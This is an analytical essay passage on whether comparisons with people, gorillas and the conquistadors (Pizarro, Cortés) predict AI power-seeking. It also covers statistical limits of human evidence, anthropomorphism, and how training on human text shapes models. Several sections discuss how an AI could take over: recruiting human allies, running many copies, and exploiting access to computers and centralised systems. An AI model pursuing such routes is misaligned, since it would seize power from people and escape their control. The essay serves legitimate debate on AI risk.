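### Unworldly geniuses and kind people

The comparison between AI and unworldly geniuses is weak even as a claim about people, because high ability in humans has no strong connection with indifference to power. Able people are somewhat more likely than others to earn a lot and win office, and the personality traits that psychologists have measured vary little with intelligence.

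Perelman's aim explains his behaviour better than his intelligence does, because he could find a proof without controlling anybody. Developers could give a machine an aim like that, and we could reasonably expect it to seek little power. But we could expect the same of a much less intelligent machine with that aim, and not of a brilliant machine with a more demanding one.

LeCun's point that machines didn't inherit a drive to dominate is a good reason to expect them to lack one cause of power-seeking. But the hospital manager sought power for a different reason, which a machine could also have.

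The comparison with kind people is better, because we know more about where human kindness comes from. In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice, including humans. A reader replied that people tend to be kind within their group because they depend on each other. An AI that didn't depend on people would not have that reason to be nice.

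Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. That could give a capable system a reason to cooperate with people for now, but that reason would weaken as machines took over supplying these. Machines also lack the long evolutionary history that turned people's dependence on each other into feelings.

But a kind person helps because she cares, whatever made caring evolve. If training gave a machine something that worked the same way, the comparison with kind people would be a good guide to its behaviour, even though its kindness had a different origin. We can't use the comparison to judge how likely training is to do this, which is what Soares and the shard theorists disagree about.

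### Humans and gorillas

Stuart Russell's best-known analogy is the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) reasons that intelligence gives humans power over other species, so if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to find a way to keep control of something more powerful.

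Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists technology, strength in numbers and cunning as the things that protect people from gorillas, elephants and tigers. An advanced AI could have all three. It could design tools, run as thousands of copies and outwit its opponents.

Humans didn't get their power from individual intelligence alone. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands and had no control over the planet. They became powerful by passing on what they learned, so that each generation could start with the tools and knowledge of the last. A highly intelligent machine without access to this knowledge might be as helpless as a person alone in a forest, but developers train AI systems on much of what humanity has written down. The human need for accumulated knowledge therefore offers little reassurance about AI.

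Some critics reject the gorilla analogy because machines have a different origin. Human Progress points out that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and asks why a machine with another history would want to dominate anyone. This is a fair question about motive, but the analogy is mainly about power. People endangered gorillas by clearing forests for farms and hunting them for meat, not because they wanted to rule them. The analogy does assume that machines would want something that conflicts with our interests, and it gives no evidence of that.

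People have also protected gorillas, which is largely why the number of mountain gorillas has risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Optimists can cite such examples too. One of Caplan's readers quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as saying that people are much cleverer than ants but don't exterminate them, apart from the few that invade their homes. Another reader replies that ants do useful work in nature and can't threaten us, whereas people might be the only threat to a superintelligence. In both examples, people decide what happens to the weaker species.

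Gorillas also had no part in designing humans. Edoardo Campanella (2024) notes that the human lineage arose from the ancestors of gorillas by pure chance. People build AI on purpose, and can inspect it, retrain it and decide not to release it. This difference matters a great deal while those controls work. If the controls fail, the difference matters only if people have already given the AI aims that people find acceptable.

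### Pizarro and the Inca empire

The gorilla analogy involves a large difference in ability, but the Spanish conquest of Peru shows how much a small group can do with a much smaller advantage. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 soldiers in the Inca empire, which was in the middle of a civil war and a devastating plague. Pizarro told the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and gave orders through him for months before murdering him. Pizarro then allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital.

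*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) compares this with two other conquests from the same period. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and defeated the Aztecs two years later with the help of 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

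Kokotajlo suspects that the invaders won because they were better at strategy and diplomacy as well as better armed. The Spanish and Portuguese had done this sort of thing before, so they knew when they could break a promise and how to turn local rivals against each other. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He offers this as a non-expert's guess.

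An AI could have several of these advantages. It might find human allies, and Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between ordinary people and people with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up in charge. It would lack the experience of earlier conquests, though greater intelligence might make up for that. Disease wouldn't affect it, but it would need electricity and hardware, which people could cut off or destroy. Unlike the Incas, who had little warning, people have discussed AI takeovers for decades. But companies are connecting AI agents to their computers, which gives AI more access than the Incas gave Pizarro.

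Like the gorilla analogy, the conquistador analogy can't show that an AI would want to conquer anybody, since the Spaniards came to Peru for gold and rank. It is most useful against the belief that a small group needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over a large society. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had written about these cases because people had too simple a picture of how takeovers work. He had read more history by then and hadn't changed his mind. But he warned in the original essay that a few historical cases don't prove anything about AI.

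### Three statistical limits

Even where a mechanism is plausible, human evidence has limits that more data won't remove. One is that people cover a narrow range of ability. Someone who had studied water only between 20 and 80 degrees Celsius would know that it expands a little as it warms, but would have no reason to expect steam. Similarly, a trend among people with IQs between 70 and 145 might flatten, reverse or become meaningless for a mind far beyond that range.

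IQ ranks people against each other, so the scale has a fairly low upper limit. A score of 190 is 6 standard deviations above average. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, about one person in a billion would reach it, or eight people alive today. An "IQ of 1,000" would describe a position in a population that doesn't exist. AI systems also have very uneven skills. Russell gives the examples of a search engine, which remembers very well but can't plan, and a chess program, which has the opposite strength and weakness. Placing such systems on a single human scale hides the differences that matter most for predicting what they will do.

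Another limit is that all people have much the same kind of brain and the same evolutionary history. Eight billion people are a lot of evidence about humans but roughly one case of an intelligent species. Statisticians face a similar problem when they survey many people from the same village. The number of independent cases is then roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of people, and ρ measures how much more alike members of the same group are than members of different groups, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). When n is 8 billion, the result is almost exactly 1/ρ.

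| Likeness within a kind of mind (ρ) | Independent cases that 8 billion people provide |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows the value of ρ for kindness or ambition across all possible minds. But unless it is tiny, studying another million Swedish conscripts would add almost nothing to what we know about minds in general. Research on AI has the same problem, because 25 language models that learned from much the same text are not 25 independent cases.

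One case is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold can be confident about all other pure gold, because the cause of the melting point is the same in every sample. To generalize from humans to machines in this way, we would need to know that whatever makes people kind or ambitious comes from being intelligent and not from being a primate, which is the point in dispute.

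Finally, people often choose their cases after reaching a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that advocates of an analogy emphasise the similarities, while critics emphasise the differences. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* sets out to show that fears about superintelligence fit historical patterns, and collects Pizarro, Cortés, the Norman knights, the Bolsheviks and the East India Company as examples. The collection shows that small groups have taken power in many different ways, but not how often such attempts work. Three successful conquests would make equally gripping stories whether 10 small groups had tried, a success rate of 30%, or 1,000 had, a rate of 0.3%.

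Kokotajlo anticipated this objection. He argues that three such conquests from one corner of Europe in a single period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors didn't have many failures. He also says he had never heard of Afonso when he started writing. He predicted a third case like those of Cortés and Pizarro, and then found one. That is better than choosing all three in advance, but he was still looking for a success.

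Some conquistadors failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto helped Pizarro capture the Inca emperor, then spent three years marching through what is now the southern United States without finding an empire to seize, and died there in 1542. These men had similar weapons and experience to the famous conquerors. Perhaps they failed partly because they found no single ruler to take hostage. If so, studying the failures too is more useful than studying only the successes, because it suggests that societies that depend on a few central systems may be easier for an AI to take over than societies that don't.

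According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, most stories about the future are too specific to be probable, and their short chains of cause and effect leave out most of what happens in reality. A fairer approach is to choose a type of event first, such as attempts at conquest by small forces, and then count how many of the recorded attempts succeeded. Someone would still have to decide whether an attempt by an AI belongs in that group.

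### What human cases can establish

A single human case can refute a universal claim. Perelman refutes the claim that every highly intelligent agent tries to dominate others, and Göring refutes the claim that intelligence always brings decency. Each also shows that his combination of traits is possible in at least one kind of mind, but this doesn't show that today's training methods are likely to produce it in an AI.

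Human research can also suggest mechanisms to test in machines. In the Swiss leadership experiment, people who had endorsed a standard often broke it when they gained power. Researchers could ask AI agents for their standards, then give them control over more of the other agents' money and see whether they keep to those standards. If the agents' behaviour got worse in the same way, that would be evidence about those agents, whatever caused the effect in people.

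Human cases can't give the probability that a machine will be peaceful. The reason is clearest with two explanations of why many intelligent people are kind. One is that intelligence itself produces kindness. The other is that evolution and upbringing produce it. Suppose someone gives the first explanation a 30% chance and the second 70%, and that either would make it 90% likely that a randomly chosen physicist is kind. After she meets a kind physicist, the chance of the first explanation should be

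(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

She could meet a thousand kind physicists without learning which explanation is right, because both predict them equally well. But the explanations make very different predictions about an intelligent machine with neither human ancestry nor a human upbringing. To choose between them, she needs evidence on which their predictions differ, such as whether people become kinder as their ability rises, or how machines with different training behave.

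### Who is being anthropomorphic

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to things that aren't human, and each side of the debate accuses the other of it. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He says despots come from natural selection acting on the testosterone-sensitive circuits of one primate species, so there is no reason to expect them among machines. Elsewhere, he traces the fear of AI takeover to the myths of Prometheus and Pandora.

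Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that a machine will pursue survival and resources as steps towards whatever objective it has, even if nobody builds in a desire for them. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without seeming to know about this idea, called instrumental convergence. Pinker's criticism is right about films in which robots resent their masters, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument, which doesn't assume that machines have emotions.

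Pessimists, in turn, complain that optimists imagine a machine with human decency. A person who became very powerful might grow bored, feel guilty or want to be liked, but a machine might do none of these things. On this view, expecting a superintelligence to be content with a comfortable job is as anthropomorphic as expecting it to want to rule.

Both sides use human and animal examples. LeCun cites Einstein and the clever staff member, and Boudry cites dogs. Russell, who insists that his argument doesn't depend on human drives, uses chimpanzees to answer the claim that intelligence has too many dimensions for anything to be smarter than humans. He says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but survive only because people allow it. Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution* observes that both excited and alarmed commentators on AI have turned to history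 for analogies.

Using human examples to think about a superintelligence can't be a mistake in itself, because there is little else to compare it with. The mistake is attributing a human trait to a machine without any reason to think that the cause of the trait is present. It is reasonable to expect a chess program to protect its queen, because losing the queen makes winning harder, but not to expect it to sulk after losing, because nothing in it functions like hurt pride. Human Progress reasons similarly when it argues that fearing intelligent aliens wouldn't be anthropomorphic, since natural selection would probably have shaped them too.

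The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake, refusing to see humanlike traits in animals that have them. Some people make a similar mistake about AI when they dismiss any humanlike motive as impossible in a machine without asking how the machine acquired its behaviour.

### What training on human text changes

When Omohundro published his paper on AI drives in 2008 and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, nobody knew how developers would build advanced AI. The standard examples were machines that somebody had programmed with a goal. Human psychology was relevant to such a machine mainly through the people who chose the goal. Pessimists could reasonably say that its motives might be unlike any human's, and optimists that it had no way to acquire a lust for power.

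Language models make both claims harder to defend. People's motives affect what they write, so a model that predicts the writing well has to represent those motives to some extent. This is the kind of causal connection Hesse wanted, and it runs from human minds to the machine. In the experiment that gives the most striking evidence for it, training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general.

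*Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025) considers whether systems that imitate people might seek dominance as some people do, and argues that this worry may project our psychology onto machines that share none of our biological heritage. That argument was stronger in 2014 than it is today, because a model can now pick up patterns of behaviour from text without sharing our biology, much as an adopted child learns her parents' language and manners without sharing their genes.

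Human writing is a distorted record of human behaviour. Newspapers report on the accountant who steals from her employer and ignore the thousands who don't. Very few people have ever had absolute power, so a model that has to continue a story about someone with it must draw mostly on tyrants, gods and fairy-tale kings. Even a model that imitated human text perfectly could therefore behave unlike ordinary people, especially if it had absolute power, which is the situation that matters most.

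A model's circumstances also differ from those of the people it learned from, who got tired, grew old and could go to prison. A model may reproduce the caution of someone who fears prison, but it has no such fear to sustain that caution if later training rewards recklessness. Byrnes argues that training on results may gradually replace what a system learned by imitation. Human psychology should therefore become less useful for predicting a system's behavior as the system receives more of that training.

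Researchers can check whether evidence about humans applies to a model by giving it the same games and questionnaires after each stage of training and comparing its answers with people's. In Affonso's comparison, some models cooperated far less often than people do and others far more, although all of them had learned from human writing. Human cooperation rates would have been little help in predicting either extreme.
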